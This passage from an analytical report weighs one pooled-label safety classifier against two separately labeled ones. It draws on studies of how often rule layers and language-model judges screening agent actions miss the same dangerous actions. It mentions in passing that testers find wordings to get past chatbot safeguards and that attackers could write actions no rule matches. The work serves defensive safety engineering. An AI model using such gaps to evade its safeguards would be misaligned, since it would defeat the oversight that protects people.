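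Lu and colleagues used 20 expert moderators and checked a random 10% of the labels in each of five rounds, redoing the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. They also tested a policy change in which new exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. A conventionally trained classifier's accuracy, averaged over the four risk levels, fell from 76.6% to 65.6% under the new policy. If a similar change affected a fifth of the developer's 20,000 labels, replacing those 4,000 would cost $4,000, and finding them might mean rereading all 20,000 examples.

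### A second source at a different price

In the developer's example, both teams charge $1 a label. Suppose the second team consists of specialists who charge $4 and the developer still splits the money equally. The first classifier gets 10,000 labels and misses 14.1% of harmful items, as before. The second gets 2,500 and misses 28.3%. The break-even correlation falls from 0.66 to

φ* = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.348 × 0.450) ≈ 0.38

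This drop is smaller than it seems, because the correlation between two such unequal classifiers can't exceed 0.65. The second classifier still has to catch 29% of the first one's misses, the same share as when both teams charged $1. But a classifier that misses 28% of all harmful items is less likely to catch that many.

The developer could give the specialists less money. If misses are independent and both learning curves have the same exponent, the joint miss rate depends only on the product of the two label counts, so an equal split of the money gives the lowest rate whatever the two label prices. Giving the specialists a quarter of the money instead of half raises the joint miss rate from 4.0% to 4.6%, but the second classifier then has to catch only 13% of the first one's misses for the pair to beat the single classifier. A developer who expects the misses to overlap a lot may prefer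 this split.

Suppose that labels from the second source cost $0.10 each, as a language model's might, and that this source gets 10% of the money. The first team's $18,000 buys 18,000 labels, for a miss rate of 10.5%. The other $2,000 buys 20,000 labels, for a miss rate of 10%. The pair breaks even with the original classifier at a correlation of 0.97, the highest that these two classifiers can have. The pair therefore can't do worse than the original, but only because the second classifier alone is as good as the original, at a tenth of the price.

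A developer who can buy labels for $0.10 could improve on the original classifier by training a single classifier on all 38,000 labels. It would miss 7.3%, and the pair would beat it only if the correlation were below 0.67. The developer could also spend the whole $20,000 on cheap labels. If they are as good as the expensive ones, 200,000 of them would bring the miss rate down to 3.2%.

| Labels for the two classifiers | Their miss rates | Single classifier for comparison | Its miss rate | Break-even φ |
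|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at $1 and 10,000 at $1 | 14.1%, 14.1% | 20,000 labels at $1 | 10.0% | 0.66 |
| 10,000 at $1 and 2,500 at $4 | 14.1%, 28.3% | 20,000 labels at $1 | 10.0% | 0.38 |
| 18,000 at $1 and 20,000 at $0.10 | 10.5%, 10.0% | 20,000 labels at $1 | 10.0% | 0.97 |
| 18,000 at $1 and 20,000 at $0.10 | 10.5%, 10.0% | All 38,000 labels | 7.3% | 0.67 |
| 18,000 at $1 and 20,000 at $0.10 | 10.5%, 10.0% | 200,000 labels at $0.10 | 3.2% | 0.23 |

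The last three rows describe the same pair, but its break-even correlation ranges from 0.97 to 0.23 depending on which single classifier it is compared with. The fair comparison is with the best single classifier the same budget can buy, which pooling the labels doesn't always produce. With the $4 specialists, pooling would give 12,500 labels and a miss rate of 12.6%, which is worse than spending the whole budget on the $1 team.

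The break-even correlation of 0.23 depends on the quality of the cheap labels. Suppose the cheap source mislabels some kinds of harm as harmless, so that 5% of harmful items get past the classifier however many of these labels the developer buys. Only the other 5 points of misses would then follow the square-root rule. With 200,000 labels, the miss rate would be 6.6%, and the break-even correlation would rise to 0.60.

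Mixing sources of labels can also improve the single classifier. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain the answer is. On a set of math problems, this cut the cost of labeling by 78.5% while keeping errors below 5%. If the method worked as well for harmful content, $20,000 would buy about 93,000 labels, and the single classifier would miss 4.6% of it before accounting for wrong labels.

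At the lowest prices, the number of available comments limits labeling more than money does. At GPT-5.2's price of about a tenth of a cent per label, $20,000 would pay for more than 18 million labels, but Hakimi and colleagues found only 25,974 comments about immigration to label. Having Qwen3.5 label the same comments would cost about $73 on rented computers. For about $100 in total, a developer could have both models label every comment and train a separate classifier on each full set of labels. The learning curve then gives no reason to prefer a single classifier, although the two labeling models may still make many of the same mistakes.

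## Whether separately built safeguards miss different things

On the square-root learning curve, two classifiers each trained on half the labels beat one trained on all of them if the correlation between their misses is below 0.66. Several research groups measured such correlations in 2026, but their safeguards differ in far more than labels, so the results give only a rough idea of where a separately labeled pair might fall.

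### Rules and model judges

Some safeguards review the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or running a command, before the agent carries them out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran five such safeguards on 1,119 labeled actions. One was a layer of 174 rules, each a text pattern that matches a known kind of dangerous command. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

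According to the labels, 560 of the actions should have been blocked. Under Yang's stricter definition, a safeguard misses one of these if it does anything but block the action. Under a more lenient definition, sending the action to a person doesn't count as a miss. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which sent actions to a person unusually often. It missed 55 actions under the strict definition and eight under the lenient one. The figures below use the strict definition unless noted.

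Each judge missed between 55 and 107 of the 560 actions, and the rules missed 78. Any two judges tended to miss the same actions, with a median correlation of 0.43. The median correlation between the rules and a judge was 0.01.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% gets past both, and the pair is worth two layers. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% gets past both, and the pair is worth one. If 3.2% gets past both, the pair is worth 1.5 layers, because 0.10 to the power 1.5 is 0.032. In general,

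equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for a pair is the square root of their product. The rules missed 13.9% of the actions and Opus missed 10.9%, so g is 12.3%. Both missed 1.25%, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.123) is about 2.09. A value above 2 means that the two overlap slightly less than independent safeguards would.

| Pair | Actions both missed, of 560 | Miss correlation | Equivalent layers | Share of the better one's misses that the other caught |
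|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 13% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 32% |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 0.45 | 1.32 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 0.41 | 1.34 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 0.40 | 1.34 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 0.33 | 1.44 | 42% |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 0.05 | 1.86 | 82% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 82% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | −0.01 | 2.03 | 82% |
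| Rules and Opus | 7 | −0.02 | 2.09 | 89% |

*The individual correlations and the last column follow from the counts and miss rates that Yang gives.*

The developer's break-even point can also be expressed as a number of independent layers. Two classifiers that each miss 14.1% match the single classifier when 10% gets past both, which makes the pair equivalent to ln(0.10) / ln(0.141) = 1.18 independent layers. Doubling the single classifier's labels therefore helps as much as adding 0.18 of an independent layer. That figure rises to 0.43 if the learning curve is as steep as in Sha's formula and falls to 0.08 if the curve's exponent is 1/4.

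A developer should look at the last column, the share of misses that the partner catches, before the other two. Unequal miss rates keep the correlation below 1 and the layer count above 1 even when the weaker safeguard adds nothing. All six judge pairs are worth more than 1.18 layers and have correlations below 0.66, but both figures are misleading for Opus and Sonnet. Sonnet missed 107 actions and Opus missed 61, and Sonnet caught only eight (13%) of the 61 that Opus missed. On the square-root curve, a partner has to catch at least 29% to be a better purchase than more labels, and five of the six judge pairs meet that threshold. Only GPT-5.5 with Opus would qualify if the partner had to catch half, as under Sha's formula. The rules would pass either test with any judge.

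More judges of the same kind add little. The three Claude judges together were worth 1.46 layers, and all four judges were worth 1.65. Choosing a judge from a different company didn't help much either. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. Its correlations with the other four judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, about the same as among the Claude models, but its correlation with the rules was only 0.06.

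Inputs that are hard for every judge accounted for 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond the number expected if the judges missed independently, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. The rest could come from something the judges have in common or from difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

### Extra rules that added nothing

The result most relevant to the labeling choice comes from improving one safeguard that already works alongside others. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, from 78 to 62. Each of the four possible trios of the four judges let through between 19 and 32 dangerous actions. The original rules caught between 17 and 28 of those, and the improved rules caught exactly the same ones, because the judges already blocked nearly everything that the new rules caught.

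A fourth judge caught between zero and 13 of the actions that a trio let through. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three of the actions each trio let through. A safeguard's miss rate did not reliably predict how much it would add to the others, and neither did an improvement in that rate.

More labels for one of two classifiers could be wasted in the same way, if they only teach it to catch what its partner already catches. This isn't evidence against a single classifier, because a rule layer working alone would get the full benefit of the extra rules, missing 62 actions instead of 78. Pairing the original rules with any one judge would cut the misses to between seven and 14. That comparison heavily favors a second safeguard, but adding a judge that reads for meaning is a much bigger change than adding a second classifier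 of the same type, and the extra rules and the judge don't cost the same. Yang also warns against generalizing from one rule pack that newly caught fewer than 20 actions.

The pack raised the correlation between the rules and the judges too. On the actions it mainly affected, the correlation with Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27 under the lenient definition, while the number of joint misses stayed the same. The pack had removed misses that the judges didn't share, so the judges shared a larger fraction of the remaining ones.

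### How far the near-zero correlations can be trusted

A correlation near zero in 560 cases doesn't establish independence. Before collecting most of the judges' answers, Yang set a standard for calling the rules and a judge independent, and none of the four pairs met it. Under the lenient definition, the odds ratio for misses by the rules and GPT-5.5 could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 10, where 1 means independence. A looser standard, a correlation below 0.30, didn't rule out related misses, since GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it under that definition even though their misses are clearly related.

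The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions, because their developers had tuned them on one set and patched them after seeing failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets. They missed 46 of 87, or 53%, in a third, held-out set that mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure. A safeguard with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two safeguards' misses are independent. On this set, rules with a judge beat two judges in only one of 12 comparisons.

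Every safeguard missed most of the 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. The rules' misses and the judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. All these results also come from fixed lists of actions. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that none of them matches, so the correlations are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

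When Yang collected the judges' answers again with fixed model versions, pairs of judges were still more correlated than pairs made up of the rules and a judge. Correlations were between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges and stayed between −0.05 and 0.04 for the rules with a judge. Sonnet's misses, however, fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient definition, mostly because the second collection used an older version of the model. How alike two safeguards are may therefore be more stable than how often each one fails.

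### When the test creates the correlation

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards around a chatbot and found that researchers use "failing together" to mean three different things:

- The same harmful *requests* get past both safeguards, although the tester looks for a separate wording to get past each one.
- The same *prompt*, word for word, gets past both.
- Harm gets through the *assembled system*, which the tester tries to get past as a whole.

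The developer's break-even correlation relies on the second meaning. An experiment that tests each safeguard separately measures the first.

In that kind of test, with 100 harmful requests, one of the seven safeguards, a large safety classifier, stopped nearly everything. No pair among the other six was distinguishable from two runs of the same test with no safeguards. The 15 pairs had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the test several times without safeguards and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation between those runs was 0.62, based on three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Five of the 15 pairs were above that average, by at most 0.03.

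Some requests succeed more easily than others, regardless of the safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. A developer who found a correlation of 0.6 between two classifiers in such a test would therefore have no reason to attribute it to their labels. For the choice between one classifier and two, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause, because a harmful item that both classifiers miss does the same damage whether they miss it because it is hard or because of something they have in common. But the developer has to measure the overlap by testing both classifiers on the same items.

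In the test with identical prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the results from using no safeguard. A developer who saw only the correlation between the two safeguards might conclude that they were duplicates, when neither had any effect.

When run together, six safeguards without the strong classifier let through 57% of the harmful requests, compared with the 47% expected from measuring them separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs, and none let through less than its stronger member did alone. Some of these safeguards change the prompt or the way the chatbot answers, so they can interfere with each other. Two classifiers that only read the text wouldn't interfere, but someone trying to get past both could still adapt to the pair.

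The results also changed with the test. In a second, much smaller test, the average correlation without safeguards was 0.30 instead of 0.62, and the correlations for the 15 pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. The strong classifier let through 19% of the requests, compared with 3% in the main test. So a developer can't measure a classifier's miss rate or its correlation with another classifier just once and rely on the result.

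### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a different language model for the second safeguard is an obvious way to make it miss different things. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The researchers asked pairs of models whether claims were true and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. This is the joint miss rate, so the same formula applies.

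The study got each model's verdict both from its answer and from probes on its internal activations. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With another type, it was 0.42 and 0.35. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was similar for the two kinds of pair. With the first type of probe, it was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With the second, it was 8.4% and 8.9%.

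Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlations across families were still lower, but the joint error rate fell by at most one percentage point. The models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that rate about half of the joint errors would happen even if the models were independent. A lower correlation can't remove those. Accuracy mattered more. Using probes on the models' activations instead of the models' answers cut joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

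Correlation matters more for the developer's classifiers, which miss less often. With a correlation of 0.36, the pair would let through 64 harmful items per 1,000, and with 0.26 it would let through 52. Getting the same improvement without lowering the correlation would take about 43% more labels for each classifier. Using a different underlying model costs far less than those labels, so it would be worth doing even if it gave only part of the benefit.

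Better models may be harder to combine into safeguards that miss different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure isn't comparable to a correlation between two classifiers' misses, because two classifiers that both miss a harmful item always give the same wrong answer.

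In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how quickly adding judges stops helping. They had 32 language models answer three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate to each other, each with labels from 100 people. Based on how their errors overlapped, the 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A different panel of 32 models was equivalent to 1.7 independent votes on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, the task most like a safety classifier's.

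By the standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) votes. A value of 1.7 for 32 judges implies an average correlation of about 0.58, and at that correlation no number of judges would count as more than 1/0.58, or about 1.7, votes. These votes measure how much averaging over many judges improves the result, so they differ from Yang's layers, which measure how much harm gets past a system in which any one safeguard can block.

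Li and colleagues also tried to improve small panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two of them. On all four sets of questions and for both panel sizes, some replacement made the panel more diverse and its majority vote more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges were so similar that a panel could drop one without losing much.

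This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy matters more than diversity, but the two groups chose their models differently. Gorbett and colleagues compared models by family, which is only a rough guide to how much their errors overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap directly and picked the best of thousands of panels, but they scored the panels on the same questions they used to pick them, so some of the gain is probably luck. Still, a developer would do better to measure the overlap between two candidate classifiers than to assume it is small because they come from different companies.

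### Against the break-even correlation

The developer's two classifiers each miss 14.1% of harmful items. If they were as correlated as the safeguards in any of these experiments, the pair would let through fewer harmful items than the single classifier, which lets through 100 per 1,000.

| Safeguards | Correlation | Harmful items past both of the developer's classifiers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
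| Rules and a judge (Yang) | −0.02 to 0.05 | 17 to 26 |
| Probes on models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 to 0.35 | 52 to 62 |
| Probes on models from the same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 64 to 71 |
| Two judges (Yang) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 60 to 93 |
| Toxicity judges, implied average (Li and colleagues) | 0.58 | 90 |

The table leaves out the correlations from separate tests of each safeguard because the formula doesn't apply to them. The figure for toxicity judges also counts harmless comments that a judge called toxic, so it is only a rough stand-in for a miss correlation.

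On the square-root curve, the pair beats the single classifier in every row, though by only seven items at a correlation of 0.60. With the flatter curves measured on German comments, the break-even correlation rises to about 0.94, well above all of these correlations. If the curve is as steep as in Sha's formula, the break-even is 0.38, and most pairs of judges are above it. Allowing for the pair's extra false alarms would lower all of these break-even values.

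The developer's classifiers could easily be more alike than the safeguards in the table. Yang's judges came from different companies or were different models from the same company, and the rules didn't use a language model at all. A developer with two labeling teams would probably train both classifiers from the same pretrained model and in the same way. But Yang's judges all worked from the same instructions, so separate labels might make two classifiers differ in ways that the judges couldn't.

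### Experiments that change only the labels

To answer the developer's question, an experiment would have to train two safety classifiers the same way, on labels from two different teams, and count the harmful items both miss. No published experiment appears to have done this. Several come close, but each changes something besides the labeling team or doesn't count the joint misses.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of model on the same 2,000 labeled images. Similar types made strongly correlated errors, but the errors of most dissimilar types were only weakly correlated. When they fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial news, correlations were more widespread, which they attribute to the models' similar architecture. Classifiers trained on the same labels can therefore make quite different errors, and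 a developer who pays for a second labeling team but reuses the same model and training method is giving up a cheaper source of diversity.

Other experiments changed which items each classifier learned from. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on the same data fail on the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples, especially when the datasets are small. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes classifiers whose errors were almost independent, with a shared error of around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for completely correlated classifiers. But those classifiers learned from different features as well as different items, whereas two safety classifiers normally read the same text.

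Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar check on their probes. In the main experiment, both probes in a pair learned from the same examples. When each probe learned from a separate half instead, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. The joint error rate stayed the same for both types. For the type whose correlation fell, the better probe's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21.0%, so the loss of accuracy canceled the small gain in diversity. This supports pooling all the labels and training two classifiers on the whole set, at least when the two use different underlying models. It doesn't test the main reason for keeping the sets apart, which is to stop one team's mistakes from reaching both classifiers.

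Two experiments compared classifiers trained on labels from different people. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, divided the annotators of three sets of tweets into groups and trained one classifier on each group's labels. These classifiers did better than one trained on everyone's combined labels. Using them together improved the results further, mainly by catching more of the hate speech. This is encouraging for separate labeling, but a combined system can catch more simply by flagging more tweets, and we can't tell from the improvement how often the classifiers missed the same ones.

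Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, came closest to changing only the labelers. They had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 online comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. They trained the same type of classifier on each group's ratings. On HateCheck, a standard test of hate speech detection, the classifier trained on the African American group's ratings would rank a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 79% for the LGBTQ group and 75% for the third group. On a test set of ordinary comments the order reversed, with 91% for the African American group, 87% for the LGBTQ group and 90% for the third.

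Those figures don't show whether the classifiers miss the same comments, because two equally accurate classifiers can make the same errors or entirely different ones. Some individual scores differ widely. The classifier trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings gave one comment a toxicity score of 0.12, while the classifier trained on the ratings of the group that identified as neither gave it 0.52. For another comment, the scores were 0.73 and 0.39, respectively. With a threshold of 0.5, each classifier would flag one of the two comments and let the other through. But Goyal and colleagues picked these examples because the classifiers disagreed on them so strongly. They also chose the groups expecting them to see some comments differently, so two ordinary labeling teams would probably differ less.

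All three groups rated the same comments, so the experiment also doesn't measure the diversity that comes from giving each group different comments. But Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 ratings, so anyone could split the comments between two of the groups, train a classifier on each group's half and count how many toxic comments both classifiers miss.

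## Whether separate labeling teams make the same mistakes

A labeler who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which could fall on any item. A labeler who wrongly thinks the policy permits bomb-making instructions in a short story makes a systematic error, and repeats it every time such a request comes up. More labels from the same source reduce the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. A second team can help with a systematic error if it doesn't make the same one.

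### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird proposed the standard model of random label errors in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the derivation. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the item, and a classifier's true error rate is R. The classifier disagrees with a label if the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or if the label is wrong and the classifier is right. Adding the two probabilities, (1 − e)R and e(1 − R), gives

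disagreement rate = e + (1 − 2e)·R

A better classifier therefore disagrees with fewer labels, so training on the flawed labels still favors it. But the errors multiply the gap between any two classifiers' disagreement rates by 1 − 2e. Detecting a gap k times smaller takes about k² times as many labels, so n labels with random errors are about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones.

The same factor appears in the theorem that Diochnos proves about how many labels are enough to bring a classifier's error below ε:

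n ≥ 2·ln(2H/δ) / ( ε²(1 − 2e)² )

Here H is the number of candidate classifiers, and δ is the accepted risk of ending up with a bad one. Solving for ε gives a square-root learning curve with n(1 − 2e)² in place of n. The factor (1 − 2e)² is only a rule of thumb for real safety classifiers, because the theorem is a worst-case guarantee and assumes that one of the H classifiers is perfect.

In the developer's example, suppose that the learning curve describes correct labels but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The 20,000 labels are then worth 12,800 correct ones, and a single classifier misses 12.5% of harmful items instead of 10%. Each half is worth 6,400, for a miss rate of 17.7% instead of 14.1%. The break-even correlation becomes

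φ* = (0.125 − 0.031) / (0.177 × 0.823) ≈ 0.64

compared with 0.66 for perfect labels. The second classifier still has to catch 29% of the first one's misses, because random errors weaken both options in the same proportion. Even if 30% of the labels were wrong, the break-even would fall only to 0.55.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

Real labelers make more mistakes on some items than on others. This does little damage as long as the right label remains the more common one for every kind of item. Diochnos considers an adversary who has a fixed probability, below one half, of getting the chance to change each label, and who can choose whether to change it. Learning with this adversary requires no more labels than learning with random errors.

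The guarantee fails when a team mislabels some kind of item more than half the time. With more labels, the classifier then learns the wrong answer more firmly, even if few of the labels are wrong overall. If harmful requests disguised as fiction make up 5% of the training items and a team marks 60% of them harmless, only 3% of its labels are wrong, but the classifier learns to let these requests through. If the same 3% were spread at random, the effect would be equivalent to losing 12% of the labels.

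Systematic errors are also harder to notice than random ones. If a team mislabels a fraction e of the examples at random, even the best classifier disagrees with about that fraction of the labels, so the disagreement that remains after training is a rough estimate of e. A classifier that has learned its team's systematic error agrees with the team's wrong labels, so the error doesn't show up as disagreement.

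Suppose that systematic labeling errors cause 4 of the 10 percentage points in the single classifier's miss rate, and that the other 6 follow the square-root rule. Suppose also that a second team makes systematic errors on the same number of harmful items, though not necessarily the same ones, and that the two classifiers' other misses are independent. Assuming independence overstates how well the pair performs, because it ignores items that are hard for everyone.

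| Budget | Past the single classifier | Past the pair, no systematic errors shared | Past the pair, half shared | Past the pair, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 labels | 100 | 14 | 31 | 48 |
| 200,000 labels | 59 | 3 | 22 | 41 |

*Harmful items let through, per 1,000.*

The single classifier always lets through at least 40 items per 1,000, however many labels the developer buys from the same team. If the teams share all their systematic errors, the pair has the same minimum. Even then, the pair does better at the smaller budget, because it catches many of the misses that more labels would have removed. At the larger budget, few of these misses remain, so the pair's advantage depends mostly on how many systematic errors the teams share.

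### Three teams and one specification

Software engineers have studied shared mistakes in more detail than AI developers have, because they can list a program's faults one by one. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. When the researchers ran the programs against each other, they found seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements specification. Five of the faults appeared in only one program, and each of the other two appeared in two programs.

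The shared document caused every mistake, but the teams mostly made different ones because they interpreted its gaps differently. By those counts, a second program chosen at random would be free of 78% of the first program's faults. This is encouraging for a developer whose teams have to share a policy, but seven faults is a very small sample, and counting faults doesn't show how often each one causes a failure. Comparing the programs' outputs also couldn't have revealed a fault that all three had, because the outputs would have agreed.

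In another reactor experiment, known as KFK, specification problems caused 12 of the 104 faults found in the three programs. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of those 12. Checking labels against the written guidelines may likewise miss errors that come from the guidelines, since a reviewer who applies a flawed rule will approve the labels that follow from it.

Later projects reduced these faults by correcting the specification during the work. When one team found a problem, a coordinator sent a revision to every team and made sure each acted on it. In a UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software, only two of 93 faults were shared specification faults, and both came from lapses in the procedure, such as illegible text. In the next experiment to use this method, no specification faults were left after acceptance testing, though that testing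 was also much more thorough than in earlier projects.

Labeling teams could work the same way without talking to each other. Each team would send its questions to the policy's writers, and both teams would get the answers. But the policy needs to be good from the start, or there will be too many questions to manage. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in the NASA-led experiment, compared with 11 in a later one.

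In a follow-up to PODS, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Most of the pairs that did so far more often than would be expected if the faults were independent came from known problems in the requirements. Some pairs never caused failures on the same input, because one program's fault always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, and the other's always produced a 0 where it should have been 1.

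Two labeling teams can differ like this if one reads a vague rule strictly and the other reads it leniently. The lenient team's classifier misses some harmful items that the strict team's classifier catches, so the pair still blocks them. But the pair also blocks the harmless items that the strict team mislabels.

### Where language models err together

Language models that label the same comments can also make the same errors. Hakimi and colleagues sorted the German TikTok comments into 22 topics and compared how often people and models labeled the comments in each topic hostile. Both models answered the crowdworkers' two questions, and GPT-5.2 also gave a single overall verdict.

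| Topic | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions | GPT-5.2, one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | +49 | +55 | +45 |
| Welfare and economic competition | +1 | +16 | +29 |
| Rejection rhetoric | 0 | +36 | +32 |

*Percentage points by which the model called comments hostile more often than people did.*

All the models greatly over-flagged comments about border control, and Qwen3.5 did so even more (+63) with its reasoning turned off. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to words about borders often appearing alongside negative language, whatever position the commenter takes. A second model would not have corrected this error, but it would have corrected some others, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 diverged on topics full of metaphor, such as rejection rhetoric. Other errors, such as GPT-5.2's over-flagging of comments about welfare, nearly disappeared when the model answered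 two questions instead of one. A developer can remove such errors by rewriting the instructions, which is much cheaper than hiring another team.

The rejection-rhetoric figures come from only 22 comments, and the border-control errors hardly affected the overall scores. All the large gaps are also cases of over-flagging, which causes false alarms. Joint misses are hostile comments that both models label harmless, and we can't count them from a model's overall rate for a topic.

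The classifiers trained on these labels provide more direct evidence. A few comments were misclassified in nine out of ten training runs, whether the labels came from humans, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. One combined a familiar line about accepting people as they are with a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a charged term for the culture that immigrants should adopt. It is unclear whether the sarcasm is aimed at tolerance or at assimilation. Classifiers trained on each of the three sets of labels made the same wrong prediction, with confidence between 88% and 94%. Separate labeling does little to prevent this kind of error, because the comment itself is ambiguous.

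The crowdworkers disagreed with each other too. Two of them agreed on more than 90% of comments in the clearest topics but on only 56–69% in the most contested. Much of the error in a human team's labels may therefore be closer to random than systematic, in which case more labels from the same team would help average it out. A language model that labels every comment by the same rule is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

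### When agreement proves little

Agreement between two teams can be weak evidence that a label is right. In an example from *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a labeler has to choose the better of two answers and wrongly picks the longer one, and two reviewers approve the choice. If both reviewers also tend to prefer long answers, their approval does little to show which answer is better.

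Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If the reviewers judge independently, five approvals raise the chance that the label is right to 99.9%. Now suppose half of the wrong labels come from a bias the reviewers share, so they approve those 90% of the time too. Five approvals then raise the chance to only 89%, and further approvals barely change it.

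Yang and colleagues' method, also called JABER, jointly estimates how likely a label is to be right and how likely a shared bias is. It then accepts the label, requests another review, gets a fresh label or sends the item to an arbiter. They show that a fresh label can sometimes settle a case that no number of reviews could, because the new labeler answers the original question instead of judging someone else's answer.

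In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, JABER reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average compared with estimating the two probabilities separately. In a test on factual claims with real language models, it made no labeling errors and reduced the combined cost by 2.67% compared with the same alternative. The proof that its decisions are optimal assumes the user already knows how reliable and how biased the reviewers are, which the developer would still have to find out.

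Checking whether two teams make the same mistakes takes a lot of reading when harmful items are rare. If one item in 100 is harmful and both teams mislabel the same 4% of harmful items, a specialist would have to read about 2,500 items that both teams called harmless to find one shared error. If half the items were harmful, the specialist would have to read about 26. Specialists could also raise the share of harmful items by writing harmful requests for the test set.

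### Labeling the same items again

The developer could also buy extra labels for items that already have one. If labels are wrong 10% of the time at random, the majority of three labels is wrong only 2.8% of the time. An item with three labels is worth 0.89 of a correct label, compared with 0.64 for an item with one, but it costs three times as much. The budget would cover 6,667 items with three labels each, worth about 5,900 correct labels, instead of 20,000 items with one label each, worth 12,800. The single classifier would miss 18.3% of harmful items instead of 12.5%.

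New items are the better purchase at any rate of random error. Under the (1 − 2e)² rule, the value of spending a budget on majorities of three, relative to single labels, is

(1 + 2e − 2e²)² / 3

This rises from one third when labels are perfect to three quarters when they are barely better than random, so it never reaches 1. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares labeling each item once with collecting enough votes per item to make nearly every label correct. The two approaches need about the same total number of labels, though voting needs slightly more.

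An early experiment supports this. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared two ways to spend a fixed budget of 12,000 labels when training three types of language model, on tasks that included detecting offensive language. Labeling 12,000 items once beat labeling 4,000 items three times in all 11 combinations of task and model. For offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with one label per item and 80.4 with three.

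They also tried labeling 10,000 items once, training a model on them, and using the last 2,000 labels to label each of the 1,000 most suspicious items two more times. Choosing the items whose labels were hardest for the model to fit worked best, raising the average scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points over labeling 12,000 items once. Those gains are no larger than the usual variation between training runs on most of the tasks, though choosing the 1,000 items at random did worse.

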